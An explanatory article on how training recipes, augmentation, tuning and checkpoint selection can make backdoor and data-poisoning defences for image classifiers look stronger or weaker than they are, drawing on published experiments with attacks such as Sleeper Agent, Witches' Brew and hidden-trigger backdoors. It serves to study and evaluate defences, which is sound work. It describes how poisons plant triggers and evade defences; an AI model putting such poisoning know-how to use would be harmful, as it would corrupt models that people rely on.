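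On CIFAR-10, their tables list the same flips and crops for the ordinary model and the one trained with their method. For one small network, the method raised the average margin from 0.16 to 0.24 and cut the error rate from 14.93% to 13.87%. Flips alone can't account for that difference, because both models had them. But if the method helped more on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, a reader couldn't tell whether the pictures or the change in augmentation was responsible. It is still right to choose a suitable augmentation for each dataset.

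### When the transformation is the defence

A flip can also be part of a defence, and then it matters whether the flip is random. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied a defence that combines many models, each trained on pictures changed in one fixed way. For example, one model is trained only on mirrored pictures and another only on pictures rotated by 90 degrees. Each new picture goes through a model's change before it reaches that model.

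A fixed flip is harmless even for traffic signs. A left-turn sign always appears to the model as a right-pointing arrow, and its label is always "turn left", so each arrow has only one label. Random flips cause trouble because the same arrow appears sometimes with one label and sometimes with the other.

The harmless changes gave little protection. Among models trained on reversible changes (flips, rotations and shifts), adversarial examples made against one model with a standard attack transferred to the others 59.71% of the time on average. Liao and colleagues found that most of the defence's limited robustness came from irreversible changes, such as compression, blurring and reducing the number of colours. Combinations of models based on those changes kept about 50% accuracy under the same attack, roughly 10% more than the reversible ones. But a change that destroys information can also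 destroy the detail that separates two classes. A blur that barely affects a photograph of a ship might erase the arrow on a small road sign, so such a defence needs its clean accuracy checked again on every new dataset.

The definition of label-preserving also applies to text. Some defences for language models paraphrase a prompt, or alter random characters in it, to break up a carefully worded attack. A request to "bok a table for two" is still clear despite the missing letter, but changing < to > may break a computer program, and a paraphrase that turns "at least 5" into "more than 5" can change the answer to a maths problem. These are constructed examples, not test results, and don't show how often the damage happens. Still, they are a reason to measure ordinary performance on code and mathematics before claiming that such a defence is harmless, because a test on conversation alone could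 miss the damage.

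## How the training recipe can do the work credited to a defence

Crops and flips can distort a defence test even when they leave every label correct, because they may weaken the attack by themselves. If only the defended model is trained with them, their effect looks like the defence's, as in the earlier example of the backdoor filter. The same mistake is possible when the defended and undefended models differ in optimiser, architecture or number of epochs.

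Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) encountered this problem when testing the defence in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*. The defence sorts the training data into groups such that training on one group doesn't help a model with the others, then removes the groups that seem to be poisoned. One attack they tested was Sleeper Agent, which plants a backdoor through small changes to correctly labelled images. They used the attack developers' code to make 24 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, then trained the same architecture with two recipes.

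| Training recipe | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| The attack developers' recipe | 49.1% | 14.1% |
| Jin and colleagues' own recipe | 4.5% | 4.3% |

If Jin and colleagues had compared their defended model with the attack developers' undefended one, the defence would have seemed to lower the attack's success rate by 44.8 points. Of those points, 44.6 come from Jin and colleagues' training recipe and 0.2 from the defence.

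The defence does help under the attack developers' recipe, where it lowers the attack's success rate by 35 points. For that figure, the team filtered the data with its own recipe and used the developers' recipe only to train the final model. Under the team's recipe, the defence can lower the rate very little further, because the rate is already close to the 3.0% at which a model trained only on clean images gives the attacker's answer.

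The 49.1% is an average over very uneven results, with a spread of 38.3 points. Jin and colleagues label this spread a standard error, but it is too large to be the standard error of a mean of 24 percentages, so it is probably a standard deviation. The standard error would then be about 8 points, small enough that the pattern still holds.

### Four attacks under changed recipes

Schwarzschild and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that recipes matter this much. They re-created the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, all of which leave the poisoned images with plausible labels:

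- Feature collision alters training images so that the network's internal features for them closely match those of one target picture. The trained network then tends to give the target their label.
- Convex polytope uses several altered images whose features surround the target's, so that a weighted average of them matches it.
- The clean-label backdoor alters images to make them hard to recognise, then adds a patch for the network to rely on instead.
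- The hidden-trigger backdoor alters images until their features match those of pictures with a patch. The patch itself never appears in the training data.

The original experimental setups for these attacks had little in common. Feature collision used 50 poisoned images and retrained a whole network from the AlexNet family, an early design, for 20 epochs. Convex polytope used five poisoned images and retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, a more modern network, on 50 images per class. The clean-label backdoor used 500 poisoned images and trained a narrow ResNet from scratch, while the hidden-trigger backdoor used 800 and retrained the last layer of another AlexNet. The original feature collision paper used 30 trials per experiment and the convex polytope paper used 50, but the hidden-trigger paper reported only ten on CIFAR-10.

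Schwarzschild and colleagues kept to their 100 trials and changed parts of each setup separately. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Original setup | With normalisation, augmentation and SGD | With a ResNet-18 | With pretraining on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% (no change) | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 2% |
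| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 25% |

The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used the ADAM optimiser, not stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With normalisation and augmentation added but ADAM kept, their success rates were 42% and 37% respectively. Switching to SGD therefore seems to have made convex polytope much weaker, but it didn't clearly help or hurt feature collision, since a nine-point gap could easily be chance with 100 trials each.

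The paper's figures for the convex polytope attack are inconsistent. Its main text gives 19.09% with standard augmentation, which matches neither the 12% nor the 37% in its appendix. A run of exactly 100 trials can't produce 19.09%, because each trial counts for one percentage point. All three figures are far below 88%, so the conclusion still holds, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

In the feature-collision experiment, normalisation and augmentation were added together, so their effects can't be separated. The comparison is cleaner for the hidden-trigger backdoor, because its original setup already included normalisation and SGD. Adding only augmentation cut the attack's success from 69% to 11% and raised the network's clean accuracy from 77.4% to 84.3%. A team that added a useless filter at the same time as ordinary augmentation would have seen the same improvements, and might well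 have published the filter as a defence.

A change of training recipe can strengthen one attack while weakening others. In the original setups for feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the network trained on CIFAR-10 before the attack, then trained on it again with the poisons added. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used CIFAR-100 for the earlier training, convex polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100%, while the other attacks became much weaker.

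The size of the training set also matters, even when the share of poisoned images stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. A team that shrinks a dataset to save computing time could therefore reverse the ranking of two attacks, and make a defence look strong by testing it against the attack that works badly at that size.

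These experiments measured attacks on undefended models, so they bear on defences only by inference. If a recipe alone can remove 58 points of attack success, a researcher who trains the defended and undefended models with different recipes can credit the defence with those 58 points. Jin and colleagues' test of Sleeper Agent supports this inference directly, but it covers only one attack and one defence.

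### How augmentation disrupts a poison

A patch works as a trigger because it looks much the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. Crops and flips make that pattern less regular, because a crop can cut off or move a patch in the corner and a flip puts it in the opposite corner. At test time, the attacker adds the patch in its original place, where it appeared less often during training. This doesn't always protect the model, because a network trained on images with the patch in several places may learn to recognise it in all of them.

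Stronger augmentations erase parts of pictures or combine them. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle, which removes the patch if the rectangle covers it. CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another picture and splits the label in proportion to area. If a piece of a deer photograph covers 40% of a poisoned truck picture with a patch in one corner, the label becomes 60% truck and 40% deer. When the deer covers the patch, the network trains on a mostly truck label without the trigger. In other pairings, the patch is pasted into a picture that is mostly deer and labelled mostly deer. Both cases weaken the link between the patch and "truck".

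Mixup blends two whole pictures, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂, in the same proportions:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If x₁ has the trigger, the blend shows the patch at strength λ and gives the attacker's label a share of λ. The patch is fainter, but it still predicts the label, so mixup does less to break the link.

Attacks such as feature collision, which use tiny changes and no trigger, require the network to mislabel one particular picture while classifying similar pictures correctly. The network therefore needs a small pocket of wrong answers around the target. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually between training pictures, which makes such a pocket hard to maintain. The pocket can be very small. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target picture at test time, the success rate of feature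 collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 40%.

However, damage to the poisons can't explain all the results in the table. For feature collision and convex polytope, Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation to the training that took place before the network saw any poison. A likely explanation is that augmentation gave the network features that were harder to fit to a single picture.

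### Strong augmentation as the defence

If augmentation stops attacks, a developer might reasonably adopt it as a defence, as Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. Augmentation is easy to add to existing training code, and people already use it to improve accuracy.

In the first experiment, every training image in one CIFAR-10 class carried a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Without strong augmentation, the backdoor worked 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 85%. Mixup changed neither figure. CutMix cut attack success to 36% and raised clean accuracy to 94%. When only 10% of the class was poisoned, attack success was 57% without strong augmentation, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix.

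The nine-point gain in accuracy mostly reflects how extreme the first attack was. If every picture in a class has a patch, the network can learn the patch, ignore the objects, and then fail on clean pictures of that class. One class in ten accounts for ten points of accuracy, about what the undefended model lost. With 10% of the class poisoned, CutMix raised accuracy by only one point. Each of these figures is an average of just four runs.

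Borgnia and colleagues then tested Witches' Brew, a newer attack that slightly alters 1% of the training images to make a network misclassify one target picture. They also tested an adaptive version, in which the attacker prepares the poisoned images on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

| Training method | Success of the basic attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
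|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops (baseline) | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup of two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD with strong noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

MaxUp makes several versions of each picture and trains on the one that the network finds hardest.

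This comparison is fairer than many because the undefended model was already trained with flips and crops. Witches' Brew still succeeded 90% of the time against that model, so an ordinary recipe doesn't stop every attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues found something similar in their benchmark, which set a tighter limit on the changes to each image. When they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a standard recipe, the four older attacks each succeeded less than 3% of the time, but Witches' Brew averaged 26% over three architectures.

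The claim that there is no accuracy tradeoff holds for only some of these augmentations. Mixup of two pictures, CutMix and cutout each lowered accuracy by about half a point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against them at least 60% of the time. The two augmentations that limited the attack's success to 55% or less lowered accuracy by four to six points. That is still a better tradeoff than DP-SGD, which lowered accuracy by more than ten points and did worse than MaxUp against the adaptive attack.

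CutMix's adaptive figure is also too low. An attacker who knows about CutMix can still choose the basic attack, which succeeded 75% of the time, so the rate for an informed attacker should be at least 75%. By the same reasoning, mixup's figure is 72%. Borgnia and colleagues conclude that CutMix beats mixup against adaptive attacks, but this correction removes the advantage. Each figure also comes from only 20 runs, so one extra success raises the rate by five points, and the data can't show which defence is better.

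All of these tests used CIFAR-10, and some of the augmentations would probably work poorly on digits and road signs. Cutout can erase part of a digit or the arrow from a turn sign. CutMix divides the label by area, but the information in a sign isn't spread evenly, so a strip of sky from a photograph of a left-turn sign might get 30% of the label without showing the arrow. MaxUp could be worse still, because it trains on the augmented version with the highest loss, which is likely to be the one with the arrow covered.

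Mixup is the safest of these for signs, because a blend of a left arrow and a right arrow shows both, and its label is split to match. The blend that Pham and colleagues dropped for SVHN kept only one label. But mixup was also the augmentation that had no effect when the attacker put a patch on a whole class. A developer working with signs may have to choose between an augmentation that fits the data and one that breaks up triggers, and would need to test both on signs before relying on either.

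### Recipes that hide a defence's strength

A training recipe can also make a defence look worse than it is. Spectral Signatures, an older backdoor defence, trains a network on the suspect data and examines its internal features. Within each class, it removes the pictures that stand out most along the direction in which those features vary most, then trains a new model on the rest. Jin and colleagues compared it with their own defence on CIFAR-10 in 24 scenarios, using eight pairs of classes and three poisoning rates. They counted a scenario as a success if the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time after the defence was applied.

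In the main experiment, with 100 epochs of training, Spectral Signatures succeeded in one scenario. Jin and colleagues then repeated the tests with 200 epochs, once with the same architecture and once with ResNet32, and report that Spectral Signatures succeeded in nine scenarios. They don't specify in their summary which architecture produced the nine, so neither change can be credited with the whole improvement. But results in some scenarios improved greatly with the architecture unchanged.

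| Scenario, same architecture | No defence, 100 epochs | Spectral Signatures, 100 epochs | No defence, 200 epochs | Spectral Signatures, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird to dog, 10% poisoned | 83.3% | 81.0% | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| Car to cat, 10% poisoned | 11.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Car to cat, 5% poisoned | 1.4% | 0.3% | 92.9% | 5.5% |

In the bird-to-dog scenario, Spectral Signatures went from almost useless to almost perfect. In the last row, it went from success to failure by the 1% rule, even though it blocked far more attacks. With 100 epochs, the attack barely worked even without the defence, so the defence could lower the attack success rate by only 1.1 points. With 200 epochs, it lowered the rate by 87.4 points but still missed the cutoff. Counting the defence's successes would hide this difference unless the undefended rates were also reported.

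The number of epochs may not be the only difference. A longer run needs a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, and the scoring may have changed as well. A model trained only on clean data misclassified 0.2% of cats as dogs in the main experiment and 7.6% in the longer one, which is hard to explain by longer training. Jin and colleagues' own defence still outperformed Spectral Signatures in the longer tests, but by a smaller margin.

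### The settings of honest participants

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting updates to a central server, which averages them. A malicious participant can send updates that plant a backdoor. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) examines how the honest participants' training settings affect such attacks.

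A simplified version of their model shows why these settings matter. Let α be the share of malicious participants, and let η_h and η_m be the honest and malicious learning rates. If the two groups push the model in opposite directions and differ only in number and learning rate, the attackers win when

αη_m > (1 − α)η_h.

With 10% malicious participants, the attackers need a learning rate more than nine times that of the honest participants. Raising the honest rate therefore makes the attack harder. The attackers can raise theirs too, but beyond some point this ruins the model and reveals the attack.

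The published code for one attack, A3FL, sharply cuts the honest participants' learning rate just as the attack begins. When Lachnit and Karame used a constant rate instead, the backdoor was about 42% less successful after the attack ended and faded up to 79% sooner, though clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. Part of A3FL's reported strength therefore came from a setting that a real attacker wouldn't control.

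They then varied the settings more widely against four attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants. Increasing the honest participants' local training from two epochs per round to 20 lowered the highest backdoor success rate by 13 points for A3FL and 62 points for an attack called Chameleon, with the other two in between. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also helped in most cases.

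Lachnit and Karame used these results to recommend one group of settings for honest participants. With these settings and no defence, the Chameleon attack's success rate fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, even though the attacker could retune in response. Clean accuracy also fell, from 88.9% to 84.7%. Averaged over the four attacks, the recommended settings did about as well without a defence as with one.

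The settings also changed how strong the defences appeared. Under the recommended settings, the Chameleon attack succeeded up to 59.9 points less often against FoolsGold, which the server uses to limit suspicious updates. But the attack's success also fell by 60 points with no defence, so the drop is not evidence that FoolsGold itself improved. In other cases, the retuned attacker beat a defence more often than the original papers had reported, because those papers had used weaker attack settings.

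Lachnit and Karame chose the recommended values using the same four attacks on which they report the results, so the values may look better than they would elsewhere. They found the same trend for learning rates with two other architectures and on TinyImageNet. But in a simple statistical model, the honest participants' five settings explained only about 19% of the variation in backdoor success during the attack. The attackers' settings also varied and accounted for some of the rest.

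## Whether settings chosen on one dataset work on another

A defence has settings separate from the training recipe. A filter needs a threshold for what counts as suspicious, a pruning defence needs a number of neurons to remove, and a defence that retrains the model needs a learning rate. Developers usually choose these values on one or two small datasets and publish them as defaults. The same value can have a very different effect with more classes, larger images or a different model.

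### Why a good value changes

Suppose a filter removes the 5% most unusual training images in each class. An attacker takes 500 images from other classes, adds a trigger and relabels them as the target class. On CIFAR-10, the target class then has 5,000 real images and 500 poisoned ones. The filter removes 275, so even if it makes no mistakes, 225 poisoned images remain. Removing 10% would be enough to catch them all. On CIFAR-100, the same 500 images make up half of the target class, so the filter would have to remove at least 50%. Poisoned images that make up half the class are no longer unusual, so the filter may remove the real ones instead.

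Some defences assume a certain amount of poison. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) sets aside the images that a model learns fastest, because a trigger is usually easier to learn than an object, and then trains the model to unlearn them. Wu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that leaves the labels correct, with ABL setting aside 500 images. All 500 were poisoned when 10% of the training data was poisoned, but none were when the rate was 5%, so the model unlearned 500 clean images and kept the backdoor. At 5%, the training set held 2,500 poisoned images, more than enough to fill the quota, but they didn't stand out enough early in training, so setting aside more images might not have helped.

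If the training data contain no poison, every example ABL unlearns is clean. Wang, Hong and colleagues (*Trap and Replace*, 2022) ran ABL with its default settings on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 89.81% to 72.72%. ABL's developers had reported no significant loss. Wang and colleagues believe the developers used different settings for clean and poisoned data. A defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned can't do that.

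The right pruning rate depends on how many neurons a network can lose without becoming much less accurate. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, because the backdoor may rely on them. A network that separates 1,000 classes probably has fewer of these neurons than the same network trained on ten digits, so the same rate would reduce its accuracy more. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses ImageNet settings that earlier researchers had optimised against a patch trigger, but lowers the pruning rate because the original rate reduced clean accuracy by more than the 2% that the tests allowed. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that the settings of three other pruning defences strongly affected both clean accuracy and attack success.

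Sometimes no pruning rate will work. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoored model, triggered by sunglasses, that fine-pruning could repair. After the model's training settings changed, fine-pruning failed on the same backdoor because clean images also activated the backdoor's neurons.

Image size affects defences that search for the trigger. Many look for the smallest change that makes the model put every picture in one class, by penalising each pixel changed. A 224 by 224 picture has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one, so a trigger that covers 1% of the picture incurs 49 times the penalty. The classification error, which the search weighs against this penalty, doesn't grow in the same way. A penalty weight that suits CIFAR-10 could therefore make the search on ImageNet return a trigger too small to work.

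The defence in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) has a trigger-search setting whose best value depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't know. It therefore combines models built with several values. The combination doesn't always beat the best single model, but the defender doesn't have to guess which value is best.

The right learning rate for fine-tuning depends on how well the model already fits the data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on a small set of clean images. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the model already classified 99% of those images correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed it. When 10% was poisoned, the model classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more, weakening the backdoor. They suggest this is because a model that makes few errors has little to correct. If so,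 a learning rate that is too low for a model on an easy dataset could be high enough to damage a model on a harder one.

The amount of trusted data also has to grow with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues' own defence, Trap and Replace, confines the backdoor to the last few layers of a network, then replaces those layers and retrains them on trusted images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 84.0% with 2,500 trusted images (250 per class) and 72.0% with 250 (25 per class). A user who moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and kept the same setting of 2,500 trusted images would also go from 250 per class to 25.

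### One defence on new networks and new data

I-BAU is a backdoor defence with two important learning rates. Its inner loop searches for image changes that fool the model, since these may resemble the trigger, and its outer loop trains the model to resist them. Its developers tested it on a fairly small convolutional network.

When Wang and colleagues tried I-BAU on a different network, WRN16-1, the default settings gave poor results. They then tested all 15 combinations of five inner rates and three outer rates. An inner rate of 1 and an outer rate of 0.0001 worked best on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Average attack success fell from about 98% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and to 5.9% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and three on GTSRB.

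The defaults failed on a new network, but the new values worked on two very different datasets, which counts against the idea that every dataset needs its own search. But when the same team tuned a pruning defence called ANP, the best value of its main setting was 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on the sign dataset.

On ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues couldn't get reasonable results from I-BAU or ANP even after what they call careful tuning, and they left both out of the comparison. This is weaker evidence than the successful search, because they were promoting a rival defence and don't list the values they tried on ImageNet-12. They may also have missed a setting that works.

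A sensitivity test on one dataset would not have predicted these problems. Wu and colleagues varied one I-BAU setting on CIFAR-10 and found that it made little difference, but they used one network and one poisoning rate, so values that worked there could still fail with other datasets, networks or poisoning rates.

### Default settings on three datasets

The broadest test of defaults is a November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, which covers 183 papers. They found that developers had tested only about 20% of the defences on the full ImageNet, but over 73% on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they write that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. The claim without "only" is safer, because they also report that most defences were tested on three datasets.

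They then ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, using four architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and included runs without an attack. The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in its abstract and 15 elsewhere, probably because its list puts I-BAU and another defence in the same row, giving 16 names in 15 rows.

The table shows some of the results with 5% of the training data poisoned, averaged over attacks and architectures. Without a defence or an attack, average clean accuracy was about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

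| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

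Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed at about 71% at every poisoning rate, and attack success never rose above 1.4%. Weak attacks don't explain this, because three of the attacks succeeded between 48% and 91% of the time without a defence, depending on the attack and architecture. Metasift held those three to 0.7% or less on average.

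On CIFAR-100, Metasift's clean accuracy was between 9.1% and 12.6%, and attack success reached 68.3% at the highest poisoning rate. Accuracy was just as poor with no attack, so the defence itself was lowering it. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-100 would have rejected Metasift, the only defence that worked on ImageNet. Abad and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, the fewest of the three datasets, and a defence that keeps a subset leaves even fewer. The difficulty of CIFAR-100 can't be the reason on its own, since ImageNet has ten times as many classes.

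NAD, by contrast, was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate there therefore means very little. A broken model that gives every picture the same label has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the attacker's target, and 0% otherwise. Averaging a few such models could produce a figure like NAD's 50%, which was also its rate with no poison in the data.

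PDB was one of the best defences on MNIST, with about 99% clean accuracy and under 10% attack success, but it didn't finish on ImageNet within ten hours. Neither did AIBD or the clustering defence from Jin and colleagues. These results may reflect the time limit more than the protection the defences offer. The clustering defence did finish on CIFAR-100, but the simple patch attack BadNets still succeeded against it 93.8% of the time.

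The results for ABL suggest that different teams can mean different things by "default settings". On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 79.9% for ABL, the same as the average undefended model. This is hard to reconcile with the 17-point loss that Wang and colleagues measured on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Perhaps the unlearning step had no effect in Abad and colleagues' clean runs. On ImageNet, ABL's accuracy was 69.7% without poison but 0.2% or less with any poison.

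Chance also affects these comparisons. Abad and colleagues tested each defence ten times against the BadNets attack, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A modest difference in attack success between two datasets could therefore be due to chance. The reversals of Metasift and NAD are much less likely to be, because they are differences of about 60 points in clean accuracy.

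### A score for consistency across datasets

To measure how well defences transfer, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. Take one defence d and one experiment e, meaning a particular combination of attack, architecture and poisoning rate. Run it on n datasets, and let ASRᵢ be the attack success rate on dataset i. The mean is

μ(d, e) = (1/n) Σᵢ ASRᵢ(d, e),

and the average distance from the mean is

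(1/n) Σᵢ |ASRᵢ(d, e) − μ(d, e)|.

MADS is this distance averaged over all the experiments. A low score means that attack success was similar on every dataset.

For example, suppose an attack succeeds 10%, 25% and 85% of the time on three datasets. The mean is 40%. The distances from it are 30, 15 and 45 points, so the score, which is their average, is 30. With three datasets, the highest possible score is about 44, which occurs when the attack always succeeds on one or two of them and always fails on the rest.

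A low score doesn't mean that a defence is good. A defence that lets the attack succeed 98%, 99% and 100% of the time is useless but scores only 0.7, and one that destroys every model so that the trigger never produces the target label scores a perfect 0. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero, and all three failed on ImageNet. I-BAU's clean accuracy there was 1% to 2%, Trap and Replace's was 12% to 15%, and PDB didn't finish. Abad and colleagues point out these failures themselves.

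The score also counts differences in how well an attack works on each dataset as inconsistency in the defence. WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, succeeded 99.9% of the time on MNIST, 45.3% on CIFAR-100 and 68.1% on ImageNet against a DenseNet-121 model with no defence. "No defence" therefore scores 19.2 against WaNet, more than twice its 8.8 against BadNets, which worked more evenly across the datasets.

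Applying the formula to the reduction in attack success, E, would remove this second problem, because doing nothing would score 0 against every attack. Readers would still need the average reduction and the clean accuracy on each dataset to tell a consistent success from a consistent failure.

### What tuning could recover

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their tests disadvantage defences that are meant to be tuned. They ran no tuned versions, so their experiments can't show whether NAD failed on ImageNet because the method doesn't suit ImageNet or because one learning rate was too high.

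NAD's result also fits poorly with the argument that default settings are realistic. Even without knowing the trigger, a user who saw 0.1% accuracy on ordinary pictures would know that something had gone wrong and would probably try a gentler setting before giving up. Defaults reflect real use better when the user can't see the failure, as when accuracy stays high but the backdoor survives.

A tuned rerun could start with NAD on ImageNet, using one architecture and one attack. NAD makes the suspect model imitate the internal features of a fine-tuned copy. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that imitation that was too strong badly reduced clean accuracy, while imitation that was too weak failed to stop the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Testing ten imitation strengths would take ten runs, far fewer than a full grid.

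If one of the alternative settings restored clean accuracy and stopped the attack, the default settings would have caused the earlier failure. If none did, the evidence against the method would be stronger, though only for the values tried. Both outcomes have already occurred with I-BAU, because tuning made it work on WRN16-1 but not on ImageNet-12. An intermediate possibility is that a good setting exists but only someone who knows the trigger can find it.

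### Choosing settings without the trigger

A tester who tunes a defence on attack success gives it an advantage that its users can't reproduce, because they don't have the trigger. Wang and colleagues' results for Trap and Replace show how much this can matter. The defence has a setting, λ₁, that controls how strongly the network is pushed to keep enough detail to reconstruct its input image. The figures below are for one attack on CIFAR-10.

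| λ₁ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.08% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 83.70% | 53.77% |
| 10 | 84.01% | 0.74% |
| 20 | 81.37% | 1.04% |

A defender who sees both columns would clearly choose 10, but one who sees only clean accuracy would choose 0, which leaves the backdoor almost fully intact.

A better rule for the defender is to use the strongest setting that lowers clean accuracy by no more than a fixed amount, but the defender still has to choose that amount. If the limit is two points below the 85.08% at λ₁ = 0, the defender uses λ₁ = 10 and the attack almost never works. If the limit is one point, λ₁ = 10 exceeds it by 0.07 points, so the defender uses λ₁ = 0 and the attack works 99.99% of the time. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* allowed a loss of 2% and found a smoother trade-off, in which attack success fell roughly in line with the accuracy that the defender was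 willing to give up.

Wang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 on all three of their datasets. This setting worked on ImageNet-12, where average clean accuracy was 72.0% and attack success was 6.2%. In Abad and colleagues' tests of the defence on the full ImageNet, clean accuracy was below 15%. The images come from the same collection, so the number of classes may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different networks.

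A defender can learn something about attacks by planting a known trigger in a trusted dataset and tuning the defence against it. This is fair as long as the tester then scores the defence on different attacks, but the tuned defence may still fail against them. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues tuned two language-model safeguards against a weakened attack, and neither withstood the full-strength version.

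### Choosing a checkpoint

The choice of when to stop training can also make a defence look more effective than it is. The best-known example involves adversarial training, which creates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the share it gets wrong.

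*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point, further training made the model better on attacked training images but worse on attacked test images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, using an earlier checkpoint cut robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping alone, the original form of adversarial training matched the best methods of the time. A researcher who compared the best checkpoint of a new method with the last checkpoint of the original could therefore have claimed an improvement that came only from stopping earlier.

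Stopping early really does improve the model, but choosing the checkpoint on the test images makes the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each one on 1,000 images. Each result has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points.

If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 results would be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, so the researcher would report 72.7% for a model whose true figure is 70%.

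With 10,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, the same calculation gives an inflation of less than one point. Real checkpoints from one training run also tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the inflation further. So this kind of luck is unlikely to explain a 2.7-point gain on the full test set, but it could explain all of a 2.7-point gain on a small sample, which researchers often use when an attack is slow to run. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images and using the test images only once avoids the problem.

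The best stopping point may not carry over to another dataset either. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that the overfitting was closely tied to the learning rate schedule, so "stop after 100 epochs" only suits a similar schedule and similar data. Reusing the rule for choosing a checkpoint is safer than reusing the epoch number.

Choosing the best of several repeated runs inflates results in the same way. The inflation could be much worse for backdoor defences, because attack success varied so widely over Abad and colleagues' ten runs. A developer who ran a defence ten times and published the best result could report a low attack success rate that few users would get.

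### When plain training gets the same care

Researchers in domain generalisation face a similar problem. They train a model on data from several sources and want it to work on a new one, such as photographs from a hospital that contributed no training data. The developer has to choose settings without seeing data from the new source, much as a defender has to choose them without seeing the trigger. Tuning on the new hospital's photographs would give a better score, but the method is supposed to work without access to them.

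Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method is incomplete without a rule for model selection. They found that differences in datasets, architectures and selection rules had made published results hard to compare, so they built a common test with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection rules. When they carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data, it matched the state of the art across the datasets, and much of the advantage reported for specialised methods disappeared.

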